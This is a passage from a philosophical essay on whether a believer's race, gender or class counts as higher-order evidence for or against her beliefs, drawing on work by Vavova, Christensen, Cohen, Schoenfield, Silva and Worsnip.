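# Social Location as Higher-Order Evidence: Whether Race, Gender and Class Bear on Rational Confidence

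## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People sometimes dismiss an opinion by saying "you just believe that because you are a woman", or because you are white, or because you are rich. They imply that this fact about the believer, and not any good reason, explains the belief, but they give no argument against the opinion itself. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Katia Vavova (2016) notes that people who say such things want to cast doubt on the belief as well as hurt the believer's feelings. She asks whether, when, how and why learning that such a factor shaped a belief should change a rational person's confidence in it.

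Social location is a person's place in a society's groupings by race, gender, class and the like. In *Not So Irrelevant*, Anna Brinkerhoff (2025) prefers the term "social identity" and includes religion, nationality, sexual orientation and disability. Her main example is Abby, a woman in Texas who believes that abortion is generally permissible and should be legal. A conservative friend asks whether she believes this just because she is a woman. He may suspect that Abby's stake in the answer has biased her judgement. Abby could reply that being a woman has made her notice how pregnancy affects a person's body and life, and that people who overlook these effects are more likely to be mistaken.

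Philosophers have developed these two thoughts largely separately. Writers on irrelevant influences (factors that help produce a belief but do not bear on its truth) treat social location mostly as a source of error, while standpoint theorists treat it as a possible source of insight. An older tradition gave it no role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* recounts, feminist philosophers objected to theories of knowledge in which any knower could stand in for any other, because such theories treat gender and class as irrelevant from the start.

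The question is about the believer's own social group, which may not be the group the belief is about. Suppose a man estimates how many of a hospital's nurses are women. The relevant question is whether being a man makes him better or worse at the estimate. Whether he relied on a stereotype or a staff list is a separate question about how to form beliefs about groups. The two are easy to confuse in Abby's case because she is a woman with a view on something that mostly affects women.

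### Credence and two kinds of evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.5 is exactly undecided. Degrees matter here because the charge against Abby may give her a reason to lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.8 without giving her any reason to abandon her view.

First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true, as a new weather forecast bears on whether it will rain tomorrow. Higher-order evidence is about the quality of one's first-order evidence, or about how well one has responded to it. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, prescribes drugs, and then hears from a nurse that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The lost sleep makes the resident more likely to have misread the symptoms, though it has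 no bearing on what is wrong with the patient. The resident therefore becomes less confident in the diagnosis and plans to recheck the reasoning.

Such a case is puzzling because the original evidence remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, whose gauges and maps support to degree 0.99 the conclusion that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She works this out correctly. Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get this kind of calculation right only half the time. Many philosophers think she should now suspend judgement. Others reply that the thin air has no bearing on how much fuel she has, and that her gauges still support the same conclusion.

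Higher-order evidence can also raise confidence. In an example from Chen and Worsnip's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Sherlock Holmes looks over a murder scene with a companion and remarks that what they have both seen strongly supports the priest's guilt. Holmes adds no new clue, but he is extremely reliable about what clues show, so a companion who already suspected the priest has reason to be more confident. This is *evidence of accuracy*, which suggests that one has probably got it right, as opposed to *evidence of error*, which suggests that one has probably gone wrong. Most of the literature concentrates on evidence of error, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That emphasis is a problem when the topic is social location, because Abby, in her reply to her friend, claims to have evidence of accuracy.

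The line between first-order and higher-order evidence is hard to draw exactly. Chen and Worsnip count evidence as higher-order with respect to a claim when it bears on belief in the claim *by way of* bearing on whether that belief is rational or well supported. The same fact can also bear on the belief directly. Counting any evidence about whether a belief is rational would be too broad, because it would include an opinion poll. A poll that puts one party ahead is also a sign that one's evidence favours that party. Requiring higher-order evidence to have no bearing on whether the claim is true would be too narrow, because it would exclude Holmes's remark. What the evidence supports is more often true than not, so his remark is some evidence that the priest did it.

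Their definition concerns rationality. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes higher-order evidence more broadly, as bearing on the reliability or expected accuracy of someone's thinking about a topic. This broader notion suits social location better, since a person can reason without error and still judge a question poorly because she has encountered only part of the relevant evidence in her life.

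### What a fact about one's group can be evidence of

The cause of a belief can also be a reason to hold it. Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. He remembers that the child's name is Owen, usually a boy's name, and this memory both causes his belief and supports it. Someone who says "you just believe that because you are a woman" implies that being a woman caused the belief without supporting it. Whether that is right depends on what being a woman has contributed to the belief.

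Social location sometimes gives a person first-order evidence. Brinkerhoff borrows a case from the philosopher Briana Toole about two students at a college in Manhattan. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, and because the floor where her class meets has heavy doors and no push buttons, she often waits until somebody comes along. Janie, who does not use a wheelchair, says in an accessibility survey that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth's waits are evidence about whether the building is accessible, just as a woman's experience of how her colleagues behave towards her is evidence about how they treat women. Strictly, the evidence is the experience, and group membership explains why Elsabeth has it and Janie lacks it. Once Elsabeth has described the doors, Janie can use that evidence too.

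Now suppose that an administrator has read only Elsabeth's verdict, not her description of the doors, and then learns that she uses a wheelchair. This gives the administrator a reason to trust her judgement on accessibility, so her group membership is higher-order evidence. Group membership can also be a reason to doubt a judgement. A very rich man who is sure that a tax cut for the very rich will benefit everyone has some reason to wonder whether he has weighed the figures fairly, although his wealth has no bearing on what the cut would do to the economy.

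Often a person's race, gender or class is irrelevant both to the question at hand and to how reliably they can answer it. For example, a chemist's working-class childhood has no bearing on the boiling point of ethanol or, so far as anyone knows, on how well she reads a thermometer.

The same fact about a person can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. Vavova imagines Elise, who was born in San Francisco. Her birthplace may have shaped her views on gay rights, but it does not bear on whether those views are true. It does bear on the question of where she was born. No kind of fact about a person, whether social, genetic or historical, is irrelevant to every belief. So nobody can settle whether gender or class matters to rational confidence without specifying the belief.

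Christensen also points out that the force of higher-order evidence often depends on whose thinking is in doubt. Suppose two friends work on the same logic puzzle, and both know which of them has drunk coffee containing a drug that ruins this sort of reasoning but leaves people feeling normal. The friend who drank the coffee should lose confidence in her answer, but the other has no reason to change hers, even though they have the same information. The force of ordinary evidence does not usually vary in this way between people with the same information. Similarly, if a rich man and a poor man read the same tax study, and both know which of them is rich, the rich man's wealth may give him a reason to doubt his own reading without giving the poor man a reason to doubt his.

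### Disagreement with a peer

The most exact work on how far higher-order evidence should change a credence concerns disagreement, and much of it goes back to an example in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each share is $43. A friend does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two have often divided bills this way. They usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Tonight neither is unusually tired, they have drunk the same amount of wine, and each felt as sure as usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should become less confident of $43 and more confident of $45, until he gives the two answers roughly equal credence.

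The friend is an *epistemic peer*: someone as likely as oneself to be right on a question, usually because their evidence and competence are about equal. Peerhood is relative to the question, so two people can be peers about restaurant bills but not about wheelchair access. Christensen adds that there must be no general reason to expect one of the two to be especially good or bad at judging the topic, a condition that matters a good deal for social location. He contrasts the bill with the case of a mother who thinks her child is very likely the best violinist in his school. A friend who has heard the child play just as often need not move towards her view, because parents tend to be biased about their children. Her position as a parent is a reason to trust her judgement less on this question, even before anyone has compared the violinists.

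On a *conciliatory view*, one should move one's credence towards that of a disagreeing peer. The strictest conciliatory view is the *equal weight view*, on which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as one's own. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, illustrates it with an agnostic whose credence that God exists is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. On the equal weight view, both should adopt 0.3 once they learn of each other's opinions. On a *steadfast view*, one may rationally keep one's credence when a peer disagrees. The most extreme steadfast philosophers hold that disagreement is never in itself a reason to adjust.

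Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it counts only the opinions and ignores the evidence behind them. On his alternative, the Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and how one's peers have reacted to it. Suppose that one person has a credence of 0.7 and a peer has 0.3, and that 0.7 was the right response to the evidence they share. Splitting the difference would bring both to 0.5. On the Total Evidence View, both should end up somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, because the shared evidence still favours the claim. If 0.3 had been the right response, both should end up below 0.5.

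Kelly holds that even the person who was right should lose some confidence when a peer disagrees, though in a 2005 paper he was inclined to say she need not. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently judges it unsound. By the end she should be less than certain, and if all the verdicts together should move her, the first should already have moved her a little. As more peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of the total evidence, and with enough of them the Total Evidence View and the equal weight view imply nearly the same level of confidence.

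### Whether disagreement belongs with higher-order evidence

Nearly everyone in this debate treats a peer's dissent as higher-order evidence, comparable to the resident's lack of sleep. Chen and Worsnip's reconstruction of the reasoning starts from Uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim. Given Uniqueness, if you and another person share your evidence and still disagree, at least one of you has responded to it irrationally. If the other person is no more likely than you to have done so, the chance that you have is at least 50%.

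The argument fails without Uniqueness, which many philosophers reject in favour of permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational response. On that view, two people can share their evidence, disagree, and both be rational. This possibility is less of a problem for the argument if higher-order evidence concerns accuracy as well as rationality. Each diner's share cannot be both $43 and $45, so at least one diner is wrong even if permissivism is true.

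Chen and Worsnip's main argument is that disagreement is first-order evidence as well as higher-order evidence, and that the usual classification leaves out the first-order part. Learning that one may have reasoned badly takes away support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false, since people misjudge the evidence for true claims as well as for false ones. Yet it would be very odd if a reliable person's dissent were no evidence against one's view. When someone with no opinion hears a reliable person deny a claim, the denial is ordinary first-order evidence against it, and Chen and Worsnip see no reason why that should change when the hearer already has a belief. Christensen had already granted in passing that the friend's answer is partly just evidence that the share is $45.

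Their correction matters more in cases unlike the restaurant one. The higher-order argument requires two people with the same evidence and equal skill, but people in different social locations often have different evidence. The first-order argument requires only that the other person is generally reliable. When Elsabeth reports that the building is inaccessible, Janie has testimony, from someone who may well know things she does not, that her belief is false. But she has no particular reason to think she reasoned badly from what she had noticed.

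### The possible answers

Someone who learns that her social location helped shape a belief might have reason to lower her credence, as Abby's friend supposes. We should expect this if a social position mainly gives people a stake in the answer. But she might have reason to raise her credence if her position has given her better evidence or made her better at recognising evidence.

Brinkerhoff argues that the same fact about a person, such as her race, gender or class, can be evidence of error and evidence of accuracy at once. She should revise her belief if the evidence of error is stronger in her particular case, and may keep it if the evidence of accuracy is stronger or the two balance.

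Finally, social location might do neither. A philosopher who denies that higher-order evidence ever bears on first-order beliefs will tell Abby to look at the arguments about abortion and ignore what made her receptive to them. Abby then keeps her credence, just as she does when Brinkerhoff's two kinds of evidence balance each other. But on Brinkerhoff's account, one more fact about how being a woman has affected Abby's judgement could upset that balance.

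## When learning where a belief came from is a reason to doubt it

John Stuart Mill raised the worry in *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that people who admit they could be wrong as individuals still trust the opinion of "the world", by which each of them means the part of it they have met, such as their party, church or class. It does not trouble them that accident decided which part this was, and that the causes that made someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Mill was arguing for free discussion, because people who may be wrong need to hear the other side. He did not conclude that the churchman should leave his church.

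C. S. Lewis attacked this way of thinking in a 1940s essay called "Bulverism". Its imaginary hero, Ezekiel Bulver, is five when he hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers that he says so because he is a man. The boy realises that he need never refute anybody, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining why he went wrong. He also pointed out that opposing sides can both use this tactic. The communist can trace the capitalist's economics to his interests, and the capitalist can do the same to the communist, without either of them discussing the economics itself.

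The genetic fallacy is rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained their laboratory results.

Learning where a belief came from can still be a reason to doubt it. Vavova imagines learning that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnotist's work has no bearing on which city is the capital, but you should now doubt that it is Portland. Bulver's father can produce a proof that other people can check without trusting him, whereas someone whose belief came from hypnosis has no other support for it. Most opinions about politics and society fall between these two cases. There are arguments for them, but how strong those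 arguments seem to someone depends on her judgement, which her social position may have affected.

Lewis's rule is a good one for debates, but it does not settle what Bulver's father should think if he found solid evidence that men misjudge triangles.

### Cohen's upbringing and his choice of university

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this problem about his own beliefs. He grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained an egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture he published in 2000, he admits that he holds his egalitarian views because his upbringing instilled them. Had he grown up in the city's upper-middle-class Jewish area instead of its working-class one, he might have absorbed less radical views that were just as well supported.

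Cohen asks his audience to imagine identical twins separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to reply to them. Then each realises that if she had grown up in her sister's place, she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith. He thinks this should make it harder for either to keep her conviction, although neither has learned a new argument.

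He argues that upbringing, not the quality of her evidence or thinking, explains why one twin is a Presbyterian *rather than* a Catholic. He does not say that such beliefs are groundless, or that the twins never reflected on them. Unlike either twin, a person whose parents taught him that the earth is round can reasonably say that his grounds are far better than a flat-earther's, even though he too would have believed otherwise if flat-earthers had raised him.

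Cohen turns the thought into an argument with three premises:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack such a reason when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can easily come to see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, without having better grounds than those who disagree.

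The argument implies that a great many ordinary convictions are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument is sound, but he could not easily find the mistake in it. He called the result a paradox because we do not normally think of these convictions as irrational. He also answers the objection that a believer sees a deeper case for her own view than outsiders do because she has lived among its best defenders. He says the people on the other side have lived among the best defenders of their view, so she has no reason to think they see a shallower case for it than she sees for hers.

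Another reply is that religion and politics are heated subjects on which a sensible person would hold no firm views. Cohen answered with an example from a very dry subject. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it. The distinction is between statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he seemed to do so because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

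### Possible error and probable error

Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as anything that helped to shape a belief without bearing on its truth. She deliberately leaves open whether such an influence did any harm or should worry anyone.

She also leaves out any claim about what the person would otherwise have believed. "You only believe that because you are a woman" suggests that the same person would think differently if she were a man. Sometimes there is no clear alternative, since without the factor the person might never have existed. Leaving out the claim helps with race and gender, because it is hard to say what a particular Black woman would believe if she had been born a white man, or whether that man would be her.

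To find out when an influence should worry us, Vavova describes an experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data convince you that the therapy works. Later, the experimenters write to tell you that for half of the participants, the video contained subliminal cues that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data, and that all of those participants read the data that way. The experimenters will not tell you which half you were in.

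You now have a 50 percent chance of having read the data under the influence of the cues. You can't dismiss this by saying, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so luckily I was in the other group." But an experimenter who thinks "luckily nobody primed me" is making no mistake. She can't prove that she was never exposed to such cues, but she has no evidence that she was. Vavova concludes that the mere *possibility* of error is no special reason for doubt, while evidence that makes error *probable* is. Likewise, you learn nothing new if a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, but you do if she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one.

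The 50 percent is the chance that the cues biased you, not the chance that pet therapy fails, since the therapy may work even if you misread the data. Vavova's use of "mistaken" covers this case, because it includes being irrational, overconfident, unreliable or incoherent as well as having a false belief.

She draws the Good Independent Reason Principle, or GIRP, from the experiment. The principle requires you to revise your confidence in a claim "accordingly", though only "insofar as you can", to the extent that you have a good and independent reason to think you are mistaken about it in this wide sense.

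The reason must be *independent* of the disputed belief and of the arguments and evidence for it. Otherwise the participant could use her reading of the data to prove that she had read the data well.

"Accordingly" doesn't specify the direction or size of the change. If the cues made people too hopeful about pet therapy, you should become less hopeful, and if they made people too gloomy, you should become more hopeful. The size depends on how likely the influence is to have reached you, how strongly it acts, and how bad its effects are. A 70 percent chance of having seen the cues would call for a larger change than a 30 percent chance, though even 30 percent is some reason to worry.

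The qualification "insofar as you can" allows for evidence so general that nobody could know how to correct for it. If someone learns only that some of her opinions are distorted, without learning which ones or in what direction, she has reason for unease but no obvious way to act on it.

Under GIRP, a person with no good reason to think she is mistaken may keep her confidence as it is. Vavova rejects a stricter rule requiring independent reason to think that one is *not* mistaken, because she thinks it leads to general scepticism. She also rejects the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that someone with good reasons for a belief can simply consider herself lucky in her upbringing.

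### Three versions of Cohen's case

Whether Cohen should have worried depends on details that his story leaves open, and Vavova fills them in more than one way.

Suppose that Oxford and Harvard each hired one of two excellent chefs, and that a coin toss decided which chef went where. Suppose also that one of the chefs puts a drug in the food that causes false beliefs no facts can change. Cohen knows all this but doesn't know which chef went to which university. He is then in the same position as the participant who saw the video, and he should lose confidence.

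In the real case, which involves no drug, Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, and still thought so after his years at Oxford. But their graduates left with opposite views of the distinction. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, then one of these equally good universities was teaching its students a false view, and as far as Cohen could tell without relying on his own view of the distinction, it could as easily have been Oxford as Harvard. So he should revise his belief here too. He cannot avoid this by reasoning that the distinction is sound, that Harvard would have taught him to deny it, and that Harvard must therefore be the worse place to study it.

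In a third version of the case, Cohen need not worry about where his belief came from. Suppose graduate students tend to be swayed by their teachers, and this explains why each university produced such uniform opinions. Suppose also that W. V. Quine, the Harvard philosopher who famously attacked the distinction, was very charismatic, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull. Cohen would then have reason to think that teachers swayed students more at Harvard. This reason is independent because it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. It would still be independent if he had learned about teachers' influence in a psychology class that only Oxford offered.

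### Beliefs traced to race, gender or class

Cohen thought his confidence in equality would suffer if he discovered a twin who had grown up in a politically moderate home and accepted limited inequality. Suppose this twin also grew up in the richer part of Montreal, and the brothers disagree about whether rents in the poorer part leave families short of food. Cohen spent his childhood among those families and his brother did not. This gives Cohen an independent reason to think he is better placed to answer, so under GIRP he need not revise his belief. Now suppose they disagree about whether a just society would allow some people to be moderately richer than others. It is much less clear that either childhood was better preparation for answering this question. If Cohen judges that neither was, and if he thinks the question has a correct answer, he is in the same position as in the real Oxford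 case and should lose some confidence.

In such cases, the principle requires comparing how well different positions equip people to answer a particular question, without relying on the disputed belief. This was easy for the two universities, because Cohen had good reason to think them equal. Comparing social positions is often the hardest part of applying the principle, and people on the two sides of a dispute may disagree about that comparison too.

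A race example shows what an independent reason might look like. Suppose a white juror finds a police officer's testimony convincing, then learns of a study that compared such testimony with video recordings that surfaced after the trials. In the study, white jurors had judged officers' testimony less accurately than Black jurors had, and their errors were mostly in believing too much. He now has a reason to be less confident that the officer's testimony is true. If a fellow juror tells him only that his being white is why he believes the officer, she has named a possible influence but has not yet given him a reason to think that it leads people into error.

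She may not even be right that it influenced him. In a hypothetical city, 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men think the parks are unsafe at night. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and being a woman never makes anyone less inclined to think so, then about 50 of every 60 women who hold the belief would have held it anyway. Being a woman made the difference for about 10, so a randomly chosen woman who holds the belief has about a one in six chance of holding it because she is a woman. The contrast between Oxford and Harvard was much sharper, so Cohen had better reason to think that his university had made the difference for him.

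Even if being a woman did lead her to believe that the parks are unsafe, it may have done so by giving her evidence. Suppose men have followed her through the park after dark. Her gender is an irrelevant influence by Vavova's definition, because it helped to shape her belief but does not itself bear on whether the parks are unsafe. But it shaped her belief through experiences that do bear on that. Someone who told her "You just believe that because you are a woman" would be right about the influence of her gender but wrong to say "just", and the remark would give her no reason for doubt.

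### Whether the worry is only about disagreement

Cohen noticed his problem because other philosophers disagreed with him, and the twins notice theirs when they meet. Disagreement may therefore be the only reason for doubt in these cases, and White takes this view. He considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen still has reason to doubt his belief. But he suggests this may be because intelligent and well-informed professors at Harvard reject the distinction and would persuade their students, in which case the doubt still comes from disagreement.

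Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar hypothesis, that if unease about the arbitrary origins of our beliefs ever gives us reason to revise them, it does so because of what disagreement shows. He argues that the hypothesis can overcome two obstacles. The first is that some troubling cases seem to involve no disagreement. The second is that if disagreement is what matters, knowing what caused a belief may seem pointless. On the first, Vavova agrees with him that a disagreement can matter even though no one is there to voice it, when its absence is an arbitrary accident, as with the missing Harvard students.

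Vavova argues that even if every irrelevant influence comes with some actual or possible disagreement, the disagreement need not be the source of the worry. Disagreement and irrelevant influences can also point to different kinds of error. When two friends get different totals for a restaurant bill, one of them has probably just made an arithmetic mistake, whereas a belief's origin more often suggests a systematic fault such as bias or indoctrination. And sometimes agreement is no reassurance, as when someone learns that a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. Vavova concludes that both are kinds of evidence of error, and that either can alert us to the other.

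Her treatment of the real Oxford case does depend on disagreement. Cohen has no cause for concern about two equally good universities until he learns that their graduates hold opposite views. So White and Mogensen may be right about such cases. The video experiment is harder for them to explain, because the participant has reason to doubt her reading of the data before she hears anyone else's.

The difference matters for social groups because their members may share a bias. Suppose the members of a medical faculty in 1870 were all men, and all agreed that university study would damage women's health. Their agreement was poor evidence if being men made them all prone to the same mistake. A member who learned this would have had reason to doubt his belief even if no woman had ever contradicted him.

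### Whether more than one view could be rational

Another response to the worry is to deny that the other upbringing would have led to a more rational belief. In *Permission to Believe*, Miriam Schoenfield (2014) describes a very religious friend, Carmen, who was troubled that she would lack some of her beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else. Schoenfield argues that if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, learning that an irrelevant factor led you to one of them is no reason to lower your confidence significantly, but that a large reduction may be right if the evidence permits only one response.

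This answer relies on permissivism. Schoenfield's cases for it include palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs and jurors who disagree about a complicated crime. She also asks how many ravens, all of them black, a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. If only one response to any evidence is rational, there must be an exact threshold, say 28 ravens, below which the belief is not rational. She finds it implausible that being rational would enable anyone to recognise such a threshold.

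Schoenfield thinks that what led Carmen to her answer could still matter, even though both answers are rational. If Carmen saw no reason to prefer either answer, hers would be arbitrary. Schoenfield therefore proposes that each person has a set of *epistemic standards*, or rules for how confident to be given a body of evidence, which she regards as a good way of reaching the truth. One scientist may care most about how much a theory explains and another about how simple it is. Each can reasonably stick to the answer her standards support, because she does not think the other's standards are as likely to lead to the truth.

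Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that appealing to standards does not remove the arbitrariness. One reason to agree is that an upbringing can instil standards as well as beliefs. If Carmen's community taught her how much weight to give religious experience, she can ask the same question about that standard that she asked about her belief in God.

Vavova grants that many sets of standards may be rational, but replies that a person can still fail to live up to her own, and that learning where her belief came from can be evidence that she has. For example, someone who values consistency may hold inconsistent beliefs because of bias, poor memory or wishful thinking. Schoenfield herself says that Cohen may have had this kind of reason to worry. Vavova adds that learning what influenced a belief might be evidence that it is false, not only that it is irrational.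 Only an extreme permissivism, on which anything goes, would leave a person free of such reasons for doubt.

Her reply applies well to social position. Suppose a man on a hiring committee has chosen to judge candidates by how many publications they have. He learns that men on such committees, himself included, have tended to rate a woman's ten articles below a man's ten. This is evidence that he did not apply the standard he chose, so he doesn't need to ask whether counting publications is rational, or whether a colleague who looks only at teaching is equally rational.

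Permissivism also covers fewer disputes between social groups than one might expect, because it concerns people who have the same evidence. Schoenfield discusses a similar objection from Alvin Goldman, who points out that jurors who have heard the same testimony still bring different lifetimes of evidence to it. She replies that this cannot explain every reasonable disagreement, since palaeontologists get their evidence about dinosaurs from books and papers that they can all read. Her reply is convincing for dinosaurs but less so for a question such as whether the police treat people in a neighbourhood fairly, where much of what each person knows comes from her own life there.

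### How much doubt a belief's history can justify

Most facts about how a belief arose give no reason to doubt it. Paul Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, describes a person who opens a kitchen cupboard because she is hungry and sees cookies. Her hunger helped to cause her belief that there are cookies in the cupboard, but learning this gives her no reason to doubt the belief. In a few cases, the origin shows that the belief is true, as when you learn that the very fact you believe in caused your belief.

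Silva is interested in the cases in between. He calls a belief's history *disconnected* when some of its causes are not evidence for it and, without those causes, the person would not have believed it as strongly on the same evidence. His example is Reggie, who believes in God because of philosophical arguments and the testimony of people around him. Reggie notices that these reasons mostly persuade people from religious communities like his own. Like the real Cohen, he has no particular reason to think his community is worse informed than others.

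White holds that such a discovery cannot, by itself, reduce how confident Reggie is justified in being. Silva argues that this view leads to a contradiction. To put numbers on his argument, suppose Reggie's evidence justified a credence of 0.90 in God's existence, and Reggie justifiably believes that it did. He then learns about the pattern, is troubled, and lowers his credence to 0.88. Silva assumes that everyone in the debate would call this small change reasonable, in the sense that nobody could blame Reggie for responding to what looks like a relevant fact. But if White is right, the discovery changes neither Reggie's evidence nor his assessment of it. So Reggie reasonably believes that he is justified in having a credence of exactly 0.90, while reasonably having one of 0.88. Silva holds that no one can reasonably do both. He argues that the best way to avoid the contradiction is to accept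 that the discovery lowered the credence Reggie is justified in having.

The weakest step in Silva's argument is the assumption that it is reasonable for Reggie's confidence to slip. White's defenders could say that if Reggie is still sure his evidence justifies 0.90, then moving to 0.88 is a lapse, though a small and forgivable one. Silva offers little against this beyond noting that he knows of nobody who has taken that line, and he calls his own evidence that people react as Reggie does anecdotal. He also leaves open why a disconnected history should reduce justification, though he suspects the explanation involves unreliability or some other risk of error, which would bring him close to Vavova.

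If Silva is right, the loss of confidence is usually small. Reggie has about two dozen arguments, so he can become slightly less confident and remain a believer. Someone with a single weak argument might have to suspend judgement. Silva thinks, against Schoenfield, that the result also holds in some permissive cases, as long as a small reduction would be reasonable there too. He allows that further information can cancel the loss or even reverse it. If a person learns that the particular history of her belief makes it *more* likely to be true, she should become more confident. This could be true of the woman whose experiences in the park shaped her opinion of it.

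Some discoveries about a belief's origin are also too weak to justify giving it up but still make it sensible to check. Christensen's sleepless resident lowered his confidence in a diagnosis and also planned to go over his reasoning again. Similarly, a magistrate from a wealthy family might think the bail he sets is affordable, and a colleague might tell him he thinks so because he has never been short of money. He has read the defendants' financial statements, so the remark should not make him abandon his view. But the mistake it describes is plausible, and he cannot tell by introspection whether he has made it.

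He could look for more evidence about the influence, for instance by comparing his past estimates of what people could pay with those of magistrates from poorer homes. He could also show the same statements to someone who grew up without money and ask for her conclusion before sharing his own. Or he could return to his original question and count how many defendants stayed in jail because they could not raise the sum. If many did, he should change his mind because of those records, and it will no longer matter much where his earlier opinion came from.

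## Interests and desires that come with a social position

Few people can learn, as the white juror did, how their group's judgements compare with recordings of what happened. Someone who doubts a belief because of its holder's race, gender or class usually relies on a less direct argument, about what the believer stands to gain. In Brinkerhoff's version of this argument, what is good for a person often depends on how her society treats the groups she belongs to, and people tend to want what is good for them. If these desires affect how she looks for evidence or weighs it, her position can lead her into error without her noticing.

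Any of these steps can fail. A landlord may not realise that a proposed rent law would cost her money. She may realise it and not mind, or she may mind a great deal and still read the evidence fairly.

### Desires that lead to evidence and desires that distort it

In *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures argue that a desire can shape a belief without undermining it. They use "desire" broadly, to include interests and aversions. Vorano (2023), in *Influencias no pertinentes, desacuerdos, y razonamiento desacreditador*, recounts their example of an employee who detests the director of his institute. One day he wants a pizza, and while he waits for it, a trustworthy colleague tells him she has seen the director doing something disreputable. If he hadn't wanted a pizza, he would not believe that the director had misbehaved. But his desire for pizza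 only brought him to a place where he heard good testimony, so it gives him no reason to doubt his belief. Avnur and Scott-Kakures call this a *positional* desire, because it puts a person in a position to get or appreciate certain evidence.

Now suppose the colleague's news suggests that the director has done nothing wrong, but the employee wants him gone so badly that he reads guilt into it anyway. This desire is *directional*, meaning that it pushes the employee's handling of the evidence towards one conclusion. If he learns that his desire had this effect, he has reason to doubt the conclusion.

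Avnur and Scott-Kakures think that people who say "you just believe that because you are Catholic" or "because you are rich" often have directional desires in mind. As Brinkerhoff explains their view, "Catholic" and "rich" stand in for the desires that people expect Catholics and rich people to have. A Catholic who believes that the pope is infallible may want to be a good Catholic and fear losing her faith, though she may have these feelings partly because she already believes what her church teaches.

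Social labels can also serve as proxies for desires that come with a social position. If a poor woman thinks the local food bank is running short, her desire to feed her children may have led her to go there and see the empty shelves. Anyone who cites the label as a reason to doubt a belief therefore has to make it plausible that a directional desire influenced that belief.

Avnur and Scott-Kakures give two arguments for losing confidence in a belief that your desires have influenced. First, unless the things you want to be true tend to be true, a belief that simply follows your wishes is no more likely to be right than one picked at random. Second, if you have reason to think that someone, even you yourself, manipulated your assessment of the evidence, you can no longer go straight from "my reasons seem good" to belief.

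The comparison with picking at random fits only cases in which desire alone determines the belief. Usually the evidence still has some influence. Even the employee would presumably have given up his suspicion if the director had been abroad at the time. So a directional desire can make a belief slightly or much less reliable, but wanting something to be true is not a sign that it is false.

### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

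In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip describes a billionaire called Connor who would gain enormously if the government abolished income tax. Connor has studied economic policy and the moral arguments about it, and has concluded that taxing income is theft. Worsnip also describes a conservative judge who thinks judges should set their politics aside and follow a law's original meaning, but whose readings of that meaning consistently match her politics. Another example is a socialist politician with close ties to trade unions, who rejects economists' arguments that protecting American jobs from foreign competition keeps people in developing countries poor.

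These people are all sincere. Connor believes that income tax is theft, has sophisticated arguments for this, and thinks that people who are not billionaires should be able to appreciate them. So Worsnip is not accusing him of lying to keep his taxes low. A liar could campaign for low taxes while privately thinking that justice required high ones, but he would not have the comfort of believing that his cause was just. A belief can be convenient because it gives this comfort. It can also be convenient for the belief to be *true*, because if income tax is theft, Connor need not choose between justice and his money.

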